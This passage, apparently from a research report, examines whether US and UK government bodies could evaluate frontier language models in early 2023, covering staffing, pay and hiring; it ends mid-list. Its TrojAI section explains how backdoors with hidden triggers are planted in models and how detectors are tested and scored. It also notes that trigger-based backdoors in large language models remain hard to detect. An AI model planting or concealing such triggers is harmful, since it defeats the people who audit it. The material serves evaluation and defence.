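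As a developer, Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. A government test would have let it show customers that its models were safe, and it could expect to do well because it had already invested in evaluation. But the test could also have embarrassed it in public, so it had reasons both to want one and to avoid one. Readers need not rely on Anthropic alone for the size of NIST's staff, because its claim that 22 more posts would double the total matches the 22 in NIST's own budget document.

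The other counts are less certain. Anthropic called them approximate because NIST combined AI with other programmes in some years. It estimated that the 2024 request already included 11 new AI posts, apparently by taking a quarter of the 43 that NIST wanted for AI, quantum science, biotechnology and communications together. NIST's list of those 43 jobs has 12 biologists, 18 communications and public safety engineers, and only four computer scientists. The request would more likely have added about five people to the AI programme.

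### The White House, the National Science Foundation and the General Services Administration

None of these three bodies appears to have tested a large language model in early 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates research across government. In October 2022 it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles such as protection from discrimination by algorithms. Its staff could advise agencies on what a good system should do, but it had no laboratory for testing whether GPT-4 met those standards.

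The National Science Foundation pays for research, mostly at universities. NIST's 2024 budget document mentions plans for a joint institute on trustworthy AI with the foundation, and on 4 May 2023 the White House announced $140 million from the foundation for seven new AI research institutes. Grants like these could produce useful evaluation methods after a few years. But the experts would work for the universities, so officials who needed a particular model evaluated that month could not simply assign them the work.

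The General Services Administration buys goods and services for other agencies and helps them adopt new technology. It had a small centre that advised them on using AI, which is a different job from testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities. Its role was still to support other agencies in 2024, when, according to FedScoop, the White House sought money for it to help them hire AI specialists.

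When the White House did want frontier models tested, it relied on volunteers from the public rather than federal agencies. It announced the DEF CON exercise on the same day as the new institutes, and said the event would explore how well the models matched the principles that federal agencies had set out in the *Blueprint* and NIST's framework.

### What officials said later

People began to publicly question NIST's readiness after October 2023, when an executive order from President Joe Biden gave it a leading part in developing standards for AI testing. Axios reported in January 2024 that the agency had crumbling buildings and a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million. Around the same time, Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* quoted a cybersecurity director at a law firm and a campaigner for AI safety, who both thought NIST needed more resources. NIST's press office declined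 to comment.

Locascio was more guarded, telling the House science committee in May 2024 that "we can do more with more", according to Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024). By then Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by 10%, which Representative Zoe Lofgren called "devastating".

These accounts are limited evidence about early 2023. The executive order had since given NIST a great deal of new work, so an agency that was short of staff in 2024 might have had enough for its duties a year earlier. Most of the people who complained also wanted Congress to spend more. The maintenance backlog is better evidence, since nearly $900 million of neglected repairs must have taken years to build up. A remark by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NIST, is also better evidence. More than a year after ChatGPT's release,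 she told Axios that $10 million was a reasonable start for an AI Safety Institute because "we're still trying to determine what we need to do with respect to AI".

In December 2024 Locascio told Bloomberg Government that NIST had been "doing this work for decades". The resulting article, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, calls monitoring AI and testing its safety "something quite different" from what the agency was known for. Both descriptions are partly true. NIST published a paper on information retrieval in 1993 and worked on speech recognition in the same decade, so it knew a lot about measuring software that handles language. But a search engine or a speech recogniser does one task, and a tester can write down the correct result in advance.

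NIST later created the AI Safety Institute, which worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is now NIST's centre for testing AI models. If NIST had already had a team that could evaluate GPT-4, it would have had much less reason to build a new one.

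## What did defence, intelligence and national laboratory teams have?

Defence and intelligence bodies keep much of their work secret, so a count of civilian staff could miss most of what a government can do. These bodies employ many scientists and hold the classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that tests for dangerous capabilities need. If any part of either government could have evaluated GPT-4 properly in early 2023, it was probably one of these bodies.

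Some of these bodies had tested AI for years, but nearly all their published work was on systems that do a single job, such as recognising objects in photographs.

| Body | Published work on testing AI | Had it tested a general-purpose language model by mid-June 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | Trials of AI for military use | Possibly, to see how useful it was |
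| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (GARD programme) | Defences for image classifiers and similar systems | None reported |
| IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research agency (TrojAI programme) | Detection of faults planted in image models and small language models | No, it started in 2024 |
| Sandia National Laboratories (US Energy Department) | Part of TrojAI's test team | Unknown outside TrojAI |
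| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Advice and assessments of the threat | None reported |
| UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Defence AI Centre and the rest of GCHQ | Not covered by the centre's publications | Unknown |

### The Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) helps the US armed forces adopt AI, which includes testing it. In May 2023 its head, Craig Martell, said he was "scared to death" of how people might use ChatGPT, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* (2023). In June another Pentagon technology official, Maynard Holliday, said the department would not use ChatGPT in its current form. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Ambitious AI Plans Look Less and Less Like ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he was about to hold a meeting to find out what the uses and the state of the art were.

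The best evidence that the CDAO had tried such models comes from July. Its deputy head, Margie Palmieri, said the latest in a series of military exercises had used "about five different models", as reported in Nextgov's *DOD experimenting with generative AI, even as ‘potential downsides’ give officials pause* (2023). She did not date the exercise, so it may have taken place after mid-June. It tested whether the models were useful to the armed forces, and staff wanted to learn whether they could train the models on defence data, how people would use them and how to measure their performance. Palmieri's main concern was that the models made things up, and she said there were no great evaluation metrics for generative AI yet.

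The CDAO's later decisions suggest that she was right about the metrics. On 10 August the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima under the CDAO to explore uses of generative AI and guide its adoption. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also makes the task force responsible for evaluating the technology. In February 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI for a year to work out how to test language models.

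DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating large language models* (2024) explains why the Pentagon's usual testing method would not work for language models. To test a program that tells cats from dogs, a tester holds back some labelled pictures and counts the program's mistakes. But a language model might give five broadly accurate answers to one question, with differences in wording that change the meaning. Scale AI therefore planned to have defence insiders write reference answers and to put these through several layers of review.

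The contract suggests that the CDAO lacked a good testing method, since an office that already had one would have had less reason to buy one. It is weaker evidence about staff, because agencies often hire contractors to add to an existing team, and none of these accounts gives the number of testers the CDAO employed. In May 2024 the CDAO published a set of testing frameworks for AI in general (CDAO, 2024). It also continued to work with outsiders. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) describes a trial of three language models for military medicine that the CDAO ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

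The US Air Force had similar problems with much simpler AI. It had 75 years' experience of testing aircraft and weapons, and many specialist test staff. But the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that it had no service-wide group of AI experts and mostly improvised its AI tests, though the projects reviewed mostly followed sound commercial practice. According to the report, the hardest part was knowing what to test against, because an AI system's behaviour can change as it takes in new data. The report also said that the whole federal government faced the same difficulties. The Air Force had requested the study, and the National Academies committee had no obvious reason to exaggerate the service's problems.

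### GARD and the altered stop sign

DARPA's programme on attacks against AI was called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). When it launched the programme, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a person could still read but a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

GARD paid outside teams to develop defences against such tricks. Intel was the prime contractor on one four-year project, with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The programme also produced Armory, free software that tests a defence against known attacks and lets researchers repeat the test under different conditions (DARPA, 2021). GARD also used a public benchmark of physical "patches", patterns that an attacker places in a scene to confuse an AI system (ExecutiveGov, 2021).

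People who had worked on GARD would have had a head start in red teaming a chatbot, because a jailbreak is also an input designed to make a model fail. They would have known that a defence can stop every attack on a list and then fail against a new one. But a GARD tester already knew that a sign said "stop" and only had to check whether the software identified it correctly. That experience would not have helped them judge whether a page of advice about a pathogen was correct, or how much it would help an attacker. Officials also could not simply move Intel's researchers on to GPT-4 when it came out. The defensive tools reached the CDAO in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

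### How TrojAI tested for planted faults

IARPA's TrojAI programme began in 2020. The intelligence agencies wanted software that could inspect a model from an outside supplier and find any trojans before anyone used it. A trojan is a hidden rule that a saboteur has planted in a model. In an example from NIST, an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and misreads only those with a yellow square.

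NIST ran the tests much as it ran its face recognition test, except that the secret test items were themselves AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe the procedure:

1. The test team trained a large number of models and planted trojans in about half of them.
2. It published some of the models, with the answers, so that research teams could practise. It kept the rest secret.
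3. Each research team sent NIST a detector, which is a program that inspects a model and gives the probability that it contains a trojan.
4. NIST ran the detector on the secret models, on a machine with no internet connection.
5. The test team ran the best detectors on a further secret set, to check that they had not just adapted to the first one.

The test team tried to rule out easy ways of finding a trojan. For instance, it also put the yellow square, or its equivalent, on other kinds of sign and labelled those signs correctly. The model then had to learn the exact combination of sign and square, so the detector had to find a subtler rule.

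At first, NIST scored each detector by its cross-entropy. If the detector gives a probability p that a model has a trojan, its penalty is:

−ln(p) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

A detector that always gives a 0.5 probability of a trojan gets a penalty of 0.69 every time. One that gives 0.9 for a clean model gets 2.3, and one that gives 0.999 gets 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without helping them find more trojans. The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

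The table gives the average ROC-AUC in eight rounds before mid-June 2023.

| Round | Task of the models | Teams above the cut-off | Detectors above the cut-off | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 2 | 14 | 0.90 |
| April 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 3 | 8 | 0.91 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in a text | 2 | 16 | 0.90 |
| September 2021 | Finding answers in a text | 3 | 11 | 0.88 |
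| January 2022 | Summarising | 4 | 25 | 0.88 |
| August 2022 | Locating objects in images | 10 | 70 | 0.91 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 6 | 96 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Locating objects in images | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |

These averages overstate how well the field did, because they leave out every detector that scored below a cut-off, which the test team lowered for September 2021. In the February 2023 round, only one team met the cut-off. When the test team relaxed it to see how others had done, detectors from two more teams qualified, averaging 0.76 and 0.72.

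The detectors also generalised poorly to new sets of models. One leading team did well on the image models of December 2020, but none of the detectors it submitted for that round worked well on those of February 2021. In its *Results*, NIST warns that the scores do not show how good a detector is in general.

Trojans were also probably far more common in the tests than they are in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models have trojans, 90% of its warnings are right, but if only one model in a thousand has a trojan, fewer than 1% are. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models learn accidental rules, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass.

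### What TrojAI's staff could have done with GPT-4

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists no round with a large language model before April 2024. By the final report's figures, about 14,300 of the programme's 19,264 models were in rounds dated before mid-June 2023, and each of these did a single job. Only 194 of the 19,264 were large language models. Reese and colleagues say that the release of LLaMA in February 2023 allowed the work on large language models to start, because the method requires a model's weights. TrojAI's detectors therefore could not have inspected GPT-4 without OpenAI's help.

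Even with the weights, the results might not have been reliable. In the April 2024 round, the four best detectors separated the trojaned models from the clean ones perfectly. Researchers then tried the detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably, and at worst a detector did little better than guessing. The final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and an attacker can use an idea, rather than a particular word, as the trigger.

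TrojAI's staff were looking for behaviour that somebody had deliberately added to a model. A model with no trojan can still be dangerous. An honest developer's model, for example, might explain how to make a nerve agent because its training data included a lot of chemistry.

The staff were probably more useful to the government than their detectors. They had trained thousands of models, including small language models, and had built a secure system for running other people's code on secret data. The final report credits 36 people on the test teams: 11 at NIST, 12 at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, 6 at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and 7 at Sandia. The list covers the whole programme, so fewer may have been working on it in early 2023, but it still suggests that NIST had more people who could test AI models than its budget documents imply. With a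 few months and some weapons experts, a group like this could probably have built a reasonable set of tests for a language model. But about two-thirds of them worked for institutions outside NIST, and they already had this programme to work on.

With the seven at Sandia, at least one of the Energy Department's laboratories had machine learning specialists with experience of testing. The laboratories also had some of the world's fastest supercomputers. They employed the country's nuclear weapons designers too, so they had a better mix of skills than any civilian agency for judging a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. TrojAI's records don't show how many machine learning specialists with testing experience the laboratories had in total, or whether any of them had tried GPT-4.

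### The National Cyber Security Centre's statement

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the public and businesses on security. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, it published *ChatGPT and large language models*, an assessment by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J. They expected more convincing phishing emails, especially from attackers who write poor English. They thought there was a low risk that an unskilled attacker would produce highly capable malware. An expert could still write complex malware faster alone than by correcting a model's mistakes, but the directors expected this to change as models improved.

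This was a good assessment. OpenAI's red teamers had reached much the same view of GPT-4 after months of access, so the NCSC evidently had people who understood both hacking and language models. But they didn't describe any test of their own, and they illustrated the malware risk with other people's demonstrations. They were writing about ChatGPT, which they described as based on GPT-3. Judgement of this kind works well for a model that experts have already tried, but it helps much less in deciding when the risk is no longer low, because that takes repeated measurements on each new model.

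The centre's later statements are similar. In a speech that year, its chief executive said it had been focused on AI for years and listed security principles for machine learning and guidance on language models among its work (Cameron, 2023, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*). Those documents help organisations use AI safely. In late August, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the centre warned that the technology world did not yet fully understand what language models could do or where they were vulnerable.

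The rest of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence may have tested models, even though the NCSC did not mention any testing. The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has chemical and biological weapons specialists who could have marked a model's answers, and the ministry's Defence AI Centre exists to help the armed forces adopt AI. Outsiders found these bodies hard to approach even on ordinary business, as Neil Lawrence's group had found when suggesting projects for the Foundation Model Taskforce.

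### How much could a secret team have done?

An agency could have kept a team and its results secret, but the team would still have needed a model to test. Before 14 March 2023, it could have got GPT-4 only through OpenAI or one of OpenAI's partners. After that, the agency could have joined the public waiting list for the API. Without a private arrangement, a secret team could therefore have had at most three months with GPT-4 by mid-June. OpenAI had spent more than twice as long testing it, with unrestricted access.

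The team would also have had trouble asking its best questions. David C and Paul J warned that a language model's provider can see and store every query, and that the identity of the person asking can itself be sensitive. An analyst who typed a classified question about a weapon into ChatGPT would have handed it to a private company. The analyst could have safely asked LLaMA on a government machine, but LLaMA was weaker. The agency could have safely asked GPT-4 only if OpenAI had supplied a copy that ran on secure computers.

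OpenAI or another developer could have agreed to this in private. In June, AI companies promised Britain's taskforce early or priority access to their models. This is one reason to doubt that GCHQ already had such access, since the promise would have added less if GCHQ had access it could share. But an intelligence agency may have good reasons not to share, and a new civilian team would have wanted its own access anyway.

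The Pentagon's later decisions are fairly strong evidence that the CDAO had no mature way of testing language models in early 2023, since it said so and then paid for one. They provide little evidence about the intelligence agencies, because the National Security Agency, for example, would not necessarily have told the CDAO what it was doing. TrojAI gives a closer view of those agencies. Its work on large language models started late and relied heavily on outsiders, but IARPA designed the programme to be open, so it may not resemble what the agencies did in secret.

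The public record therefore cannot show how many people in the secret parts of either government could test a language model, whether they had tested GPT-4 or LLaMA, or what they found. Any findings do not seem to have reached the officials writing AI policy. In November 2023 Sam Cannicott, who had led the UK's Office for AI, was still telling the House of Lords that only industry could evaluate frontier models. He may not have known about any classified work, or may not have been free to mention it.

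## Why did so few machine learning specialists work in government?

Both governments employed thousands of people in computing and data jobs in early 2023, but few had trained or studied a large AI model. Part of the reason was that AI companies paid much more. But governments also offered very few jobs in which a machine learning researcher could do research. When the UK created some in summer 2023, it filled ten within weeks.

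### Counting the specialists

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) uses a survey of North American universities in which 65.4% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2021, 28.2% to academia and 0.67% to government. Those percentages are of about 300 graduates, so only two people went into government. In the same survey, between two and eight had done so each year since 2010, while the number going into industry rose from 76 to 195.

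The survey includes Canada and records only graduates' first jobs, so it misses people who moved into government later. It also misses those who learned machine learning in a physics or statistics department. Even so, two people a year would be too few to staff an evaluation team.

Counts of the whole workforce are far larger because they include many more kinds of work. *Federal Scientists and Engineers* (Falkenheim, 2022) counts US staff by occupation, and a National Science Foundation report to Congress (NSF, 2024) estimates how many had or used AI skills. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) gives the share of UK civil servants who were digital professionals.

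| Group | Size | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| US federal computer and mathematical scientists, 2020 | About 72,000 | Staff with at least a bachelor's degree, whether or not they work on AI |
| US federal staff who use AI or have AI skills, before October 2023 | At least 10,000 | People with any job title and any level or field of degree |
| UK civil servants in digital, data and technology jobs, 2022 | 4%, or roughly 20,000 | All digital professionals, whether or not they work on AI |

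The figure of 10,000 is a rough estimate. Federal personnel records did not mark AI jobs, so NSF estimated what share of each occupation worked with AI, and also drew on online career profiles. A scientist who used a ready-made program to sort satellite pictures could count as much as one who had trained a language model. Even so, 10,000 is less than half a percent of the 2.2 million federal civilian employees.

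The US government's minimum qualifications for data scientists do not include experience with large models. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human resources agency, created a separate job category for data scientists in December 2021, which Holden (2021) announced to agencies in *Position Classification Flysheet and Qualifications Standard for the Data Science Series, 1560*. Under OPM's *Qualifications Standard for Data Science Series, 1560*, an applicant needs a bachelor's degree in a subject such as mathematics or computer science, or equivalent courses plus experience, which is a sensible minimum for someone who forecasts demand for a public service.

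US agencies did want more highly trained people. They advertised about 1,000 AI jobs a year, and NSF estimated that about a fifth suited new PhD graduates. That would be around 200 jobs a year, although one advertisement does not always mean one job, and some of the jobs could have gone to new physics PhDs. NSF also found about 3,000 AI advertisements from federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government. Much of the government's expertise therefore came from people it did not employ directly, as in the TrojAI programme.

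In the UK, even ordinary digital jobs were hard to fill. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, reported that vacancies rose from 3,900 in April 2022 to 4,100 in October, and that 37% of recruitment campaigns failed. If about 20,000 people held digital jobs, roughly one post in six was empty. The government aimed to cut this to below one in ten by 2025. Digital professionals made up 4% of the civil service, compared with 8% to 12% of staff in industry.

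Many of the government's technical staff were busy maintaining old systems. The main police database dated from 1974 and a computer system for state pensions from 1988. In 2019, nearly half of the government's technology spending went on keeping outdated systems running. A minister who wanted ten good engineers to test language models would have had to take them off this work or hire them from outside.

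### How much did pay matter?

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades. CareerBuilder's *Operations Data Scientist* reproduces a 2026 federal job notice with a salary of $143,913 to $187,093 for a data scientist in Washington at grade 14, the second highest. Federal pay has risen since early 2023, so the same job would have paid less then.

By comparison, some of GPT-4's outside testers earned $100 an hour, which would come to $200,000 over a full-time year of 2,000 hours. That is more than the top grade 14 salary even in 2026. These testers were part-time advisers, and many knew little about machine learning. The engineers who built the models could expect considerably more, partly in company shares of uncertain future value.

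In its second progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the UK taskforce said that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned" and admitted: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The National Audit Office had already found that public sector pay did not attract enough skilled people for the government's digital plans. A special pay framework let departments add allowances to the normal salaries of digital staff, and the government planned to adapt it further. More than a third of recruitment campaigns were failing, so the extra money was evidently not enough.

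However, pay does not explain why universities recruited so many more AI specialists than the US government. According to Stanford HAI, the median computer science professor in the US earned $176,010 for nine months' work in 2021, and the median assistant professor earned $114,070. Senior federal technical jobs paid about as much as university posts, and new doctorates often start in academia on less than an assistant professor's salary. Yet 84 of the new AI doctorates in the survey went to universities that year and two went to government. Universities offered other things these people valued, probably including the freedom to choose and publish their research.

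### Hiring time

Even a popular recruitment scheme could be slow. The US government launched the US Digital Corps, an early-career fellowship, in August 2021, and the first fellows arrived ten months later, in June 2022. At that pace, if an agency had started a similar scheme on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, its first recruits would have arrived around the end of September 2023. Some of the delay may have suited applicants who were finishing their degrees, and a second round would normally be easier to organise than the first.

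The UK government also wanted departments to hire digital staff faster and adopt a common standard. The National Audit Office described recruitment as fragmented. Managers were unlikely to create a post for a language model evaluator because they had so little technical background. Few senior officials had worked in a digital business, and only about 200 non-specialist executives had taken basic digital training, against a target of 6,500.

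### Job classifications

A federal agency normally advertises a job under an official category, or "occupational series", which determines the minimum qualifications. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress gave OPM four related duties:

1. Identify the skills that AI jobs require.
2. Create a job category for AI, or update an existing one.
3. Estimate how many people each agency employed in AI jobs.
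4. Forecast how many each would need in two and five years.

The deadline was July 2022, according to Nextgov's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). In September 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OPM had completed only the first duty, by publishing a list of skills in July 2023. OPM had sent Congress a plan in December 2021, but had no count of AI staff, no forecast and no AI job category.

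OPM told the auditors that a single category did not make sense because AI work cut across many occupations. The objection was reasonable, since OPM later found AI work in nearly 30 categories, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024), and a biologist who trains models on gene sequences may have little in common with an engineer who builds chatbots. But OPM also blamed the delay on competing duties from Congress, and it put off the count until it had finished studying the job categories. It could have made a rough estimate sooner, as NSF's work shows. By May 2024, according to GAO, OPM had produced the count and the forecast but still had no AI category.

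The delay was part of a wider pattern. As of November 2022, fewer than 40% of 45 requirements in the act and two executive orders on AI could be verified as met from public sources. Agencies may have met others without publishing anything.

Missing job categories probably made hiring slower and more confusing, but they did not prevent it. From 2019, agencies could add "data scientist" to the title of a statistician or IT specialist, according to Federal News Network. From December 2021, they could also use the data science category. The lack of a count of AI specialists may have done more harm, because neither Congress nor the White House could see how few the government had or which agencies needed them most.

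### Citizenship and security checks

Federal data science jobs are usually closed to foreigners. For example, one that OPM advertised in 2026 was open only to US citizens and nationals. The general rule is decades old and excludes a large part of the field, since 68.6% of new computer science PhDs at North American universities in 2021 were international students.

If the same share applied to the 298 AI PhD graduates whose destinations the survey recorded, about 94 were domestic students. Two of those 94, or 2%, joined a government. So citizenship rules made the pool much smaller, but they cannot explain why so few eligible people chose government.

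Successful applicants also have to pass a background investigation, which is different from a security clearance. The grade 14 job in Washington required no clearance. A team could have tested GPT-4 for bias or false statements without clearances, but would have needed them to judge answers about nuclear weapons using classified knowledge. The clearance requirement made it hardest to bring in outside researchers for the tests that mattered most to national security.

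### Tools and research

A machine learning researcher who joined an agency might have had little to work with. A White House task force surveyed more than 160 employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or other resources to build, test or audit AI, and had no clear way to request them. More than half had no generative AI tools at work or did not know of any. The sample was small, and Federal News Network reported the results in April 2024, but there is little reason to think access was better a year earlier, when such tools were newer.

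Working in government could also hold back a researcher's career. The UK taskforce named prestige and the chance to learn, alongside money, as major attractions of the leading AI organisations. A researcher at OpenAI could work with GPT-4 before the public had heard of it and learn from the people who built it. In most government departments, the same person would have written briefings about models they could use only as a customer. That work could be important to the public and still leave the researcher behind their former colleagues within a year or two, with few publications to help them return to research.

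### What the US had tried

The Digital Corps is good evidence that many technologists wanted to work for the government. The White House's *Preparing to Welcome the 2022 U.S. Digital Corps* (2022) reports more than 1,000 applications in one week for a planned 30 positions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the scheme, announced 40 fellows at 13 agencies (GSA, 2022) and later gave the number as 38. GSA reported 1,355 applicants the next year and a two-year retention rate of 97% for the first group.

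The government therefore turned away about 96% of the first applicants. But the applicants were at the start of their careers, and none of the scheme's five tracks (software, design, data analysis, cybersecurity and digital product management) was specific to AI. A few fellows might have helped an evaluation team with programming, but they would have needed an experienced researcher to lead them.

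The Presidential Innovation Fellows program was better suited to finding such a leader. It brings in mid-level and senior people from industry and academia for 12 to 24 months, and it added an AI track in March 2020. GAO found that the requirement to create the track had been met, but this doesn't show how many AI researchers the track attracted. The track also covered data management and was meant to help agencies improve public services.

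Agencies could also borrow academics. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university lend an employee to a federal agency for a limited time, so researchers can keep their professorships. The Office of Personnel Management's review for fiscal year 2024 noted that some agencies used this route for AI jobs, along with fellowships and a faster procedure called direct hiring. Still, only six of the 24 agencies reviewed had included AI in their workforce planning, and another ten were working on it. In early 2023, these powers would have been useful to an agency that already knew whom it wanted to recruit.

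An executive order of December 2020 told the Office of Personnel Management to list the government's rotation schemes and recommend how to use them to bring in AI experts. The office did not publish the list and its recommendations until February 2024. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 also authorised scholarships for AI students who agreed to work in government afterwards. The National Science Foundation was still reporting on the need for these scholarships in 2024, so no scholarship holder could have helped to test GPT-4.

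### How the UK found ten researchers in a summer

The taskforce's hiring of ten researchers by early September 2023, after Ian Hogarth had found only one in the whole department in June, is a partial test of how much pay mattered. The taskforce had conceded that it could not match company salaries. It also had to follow the same spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules as the rest of its department. The Frontier AI Taskforce described several other changes that made its jobs more attractive:

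- **The work:** Researchers would test frontier models themselves instead of writing policy.
- **Access:** The leading developers had promised the team deep access to their models.
- **Computing:** Researchers would have machines for their experiments, with help from Downing Street's data scientists.
- **Outside careers:** Yarin Gal became research director but kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research.
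- **Partners:** The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment. Other specialists could contribute through their own organisations without becoming civil servants.
- **Political backing:** The prime minister released Ollie Ilott, who had run his domestic private office, to become the taskforce's director.

These changes happened at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The taskforce may also have paid more than the civil service usually did, because it had an initial £100 million. Concern about AI had grown a great deal since the winter, so the same offer might have attracted fewer people in December 2022.

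The team had experience from DeepMind and Microsoft, but also from three non-profit or university groups, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI. Staff at these groups had less to lose financially by joining a government, which may be another reason why pay was less of an obstacle than it might have been. The taskforce could therefore find people who understood large models without outbidding OpenAI for its best-paid engineers.

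Something similar seems to have happened in the US after President Biden's executive order of October 2023 began a hiring drive for AI specialists. The US Digital Service, a White House technology team, received over 2,000% more applications for AI jobs, according to Federal News Network. The starting number may have been very low, and many applicants may have been unqualified. But the increase is further evidence that people would apply when the government asked for AI specialists and made the work a priority.

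Two technology executives had given different explanations for the shortage earlier in 2023. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, blamed a "lack of will" in the public sector. Both came from an industry that governments were considering regulating, so they were not neutral. Altman's explanation fits the taskforce's experience better, because specialists were available once ministers wanted them enough to change the job.

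The taskforce's approach worked for a small team with an unusual mission, but it would have done little to fill the UK's other 4,100 digital vacancies, since few of those jobs offered early access to frontier models or the prime minister's personal attention.

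## Did the FTC and the UK regulators have the staff to examine a model?

Regulators had more experience examining private companies' products than any other part of either government, and several had hired data scientists years before ChatGPT. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, opened a new technical office in February 2023. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority each probably had more data scientists than OpenAI had evaluation staff. But none of these regulators appears to have tested a frontier model in early 2023. Their technical staff had other work, and no regulator was responsible for testing general-purpose models.

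### The FTC's Office of Technology

The FTC announced its Office of Technology on 17 February 2023. The FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* explains that the agency could no longer rely only on bringing in experts case by case. The chief technologist, Stephanie Nguyen, would lead a central team of technologists, a term that covers designers as well as engineers. Their first priority was to help lawyers with investigations and court cases. They might, for example, check whether a product sold as AI did what the seller claimed, or whether software that rated teachers had unfairly affected their pay. The team would also advise on policy, brief Congress and follow new technologies.

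In the announcement, the FTC said it wanted people skilled in several fields, including machine learning and data science. A year later, the FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024) listed the backgrounds of the office's staff as software engineering, design, research and policy, and product management. The work it said the office generally did not do included data science and building software, both of which a team needs to test a language model. Other parts of the agency had data analysts, so this was a limit on the new office and not necessarily on the whole FTC.

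The same report describes a hypothetical investigation of a digital platform, in which a technologist helps the lawyers decide what to ask, such as which data go into the platform's pricing algorithm and when it anonymizes personal data. Questions like these are a good way to find out whether a company has misled its customers. They would not work well for finding out whether GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon, because the company might not know either.

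The FTC had some history of testing products itself. In the 1950s it had a scientific division that analysed samples of foods, drugs and cosmetics. More recently, an FTC research office studied how smart televisions collected viewing data and whether Facebook delivered advertisements in a discriminatory way. An FTC investigator could easily have opened a ChatGPT account to test the model, but would have been looking for deception or unfair treatment of customers.

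The office was still recruiting in the spring. In *Three Sharp Thorns*, a speech on 17 May, Nguyen (2023) said that new staff had expertise in subjects such as browser security, social scoring, payment fraud in app stores and the privacy of genetic data. She also said that every technologist was working on cases and investigations. To form a team to test language models, the office would have had to take people off that work. Its closest project to language models was an inquiry into cloud computing, on which AI developers depend. Staff asked for public comments in March and held a panel discussion in May, but the inquiry was about the market and did not involve testing models.

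The FTC gave no headcount when it launched the office. The first clear figure came in September 2023, when the agency's chair, Lina Khan, said it had "somewhere around 20 to 25 technologists overall", according to The Hill's *FTC chair Khan says more clarity, firepower needed for AI fight ahead*. The number was probably lower in early 2023, since people were still joining in May, but how much lower is unknown. Khan was arguing that the FTC had far fewer resources than the companies it regulated, so she had a reason to define "technologist" narrowly. Even so, 25 is few for an agency that covers most of the US economy.

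### The CMA's data scientists

The UK's closest equivalent to the FTC is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It started building a data unit in late 2018, and by May 2019 it had recruited 15 data scientists. They were developing machine learning tools to spot possible breaches of consumer law online, and language-processing tools to sort through hundreds of thousands of company documents. The unit was also looking for a director to develop its ability to audit algorithms. So the CMA was planning something close to model testing nearly four years before GPT-4 came out.

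By October 2023 the number of data scientists at the CMA had fallen to nine. Hayter (2023), a letter to the House of Lords from the head of the CMA's Digital Markets Unit, also lists three data engineers and 20 technologists, who did research, gave policy advice and looked out for new technologies. The CMA therefore had more technical staff than in 2019, but fewer of the people most likely to know how to test a model.

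Neither Hayter nor the CMA explained the fall, but there are several plausible reasons:

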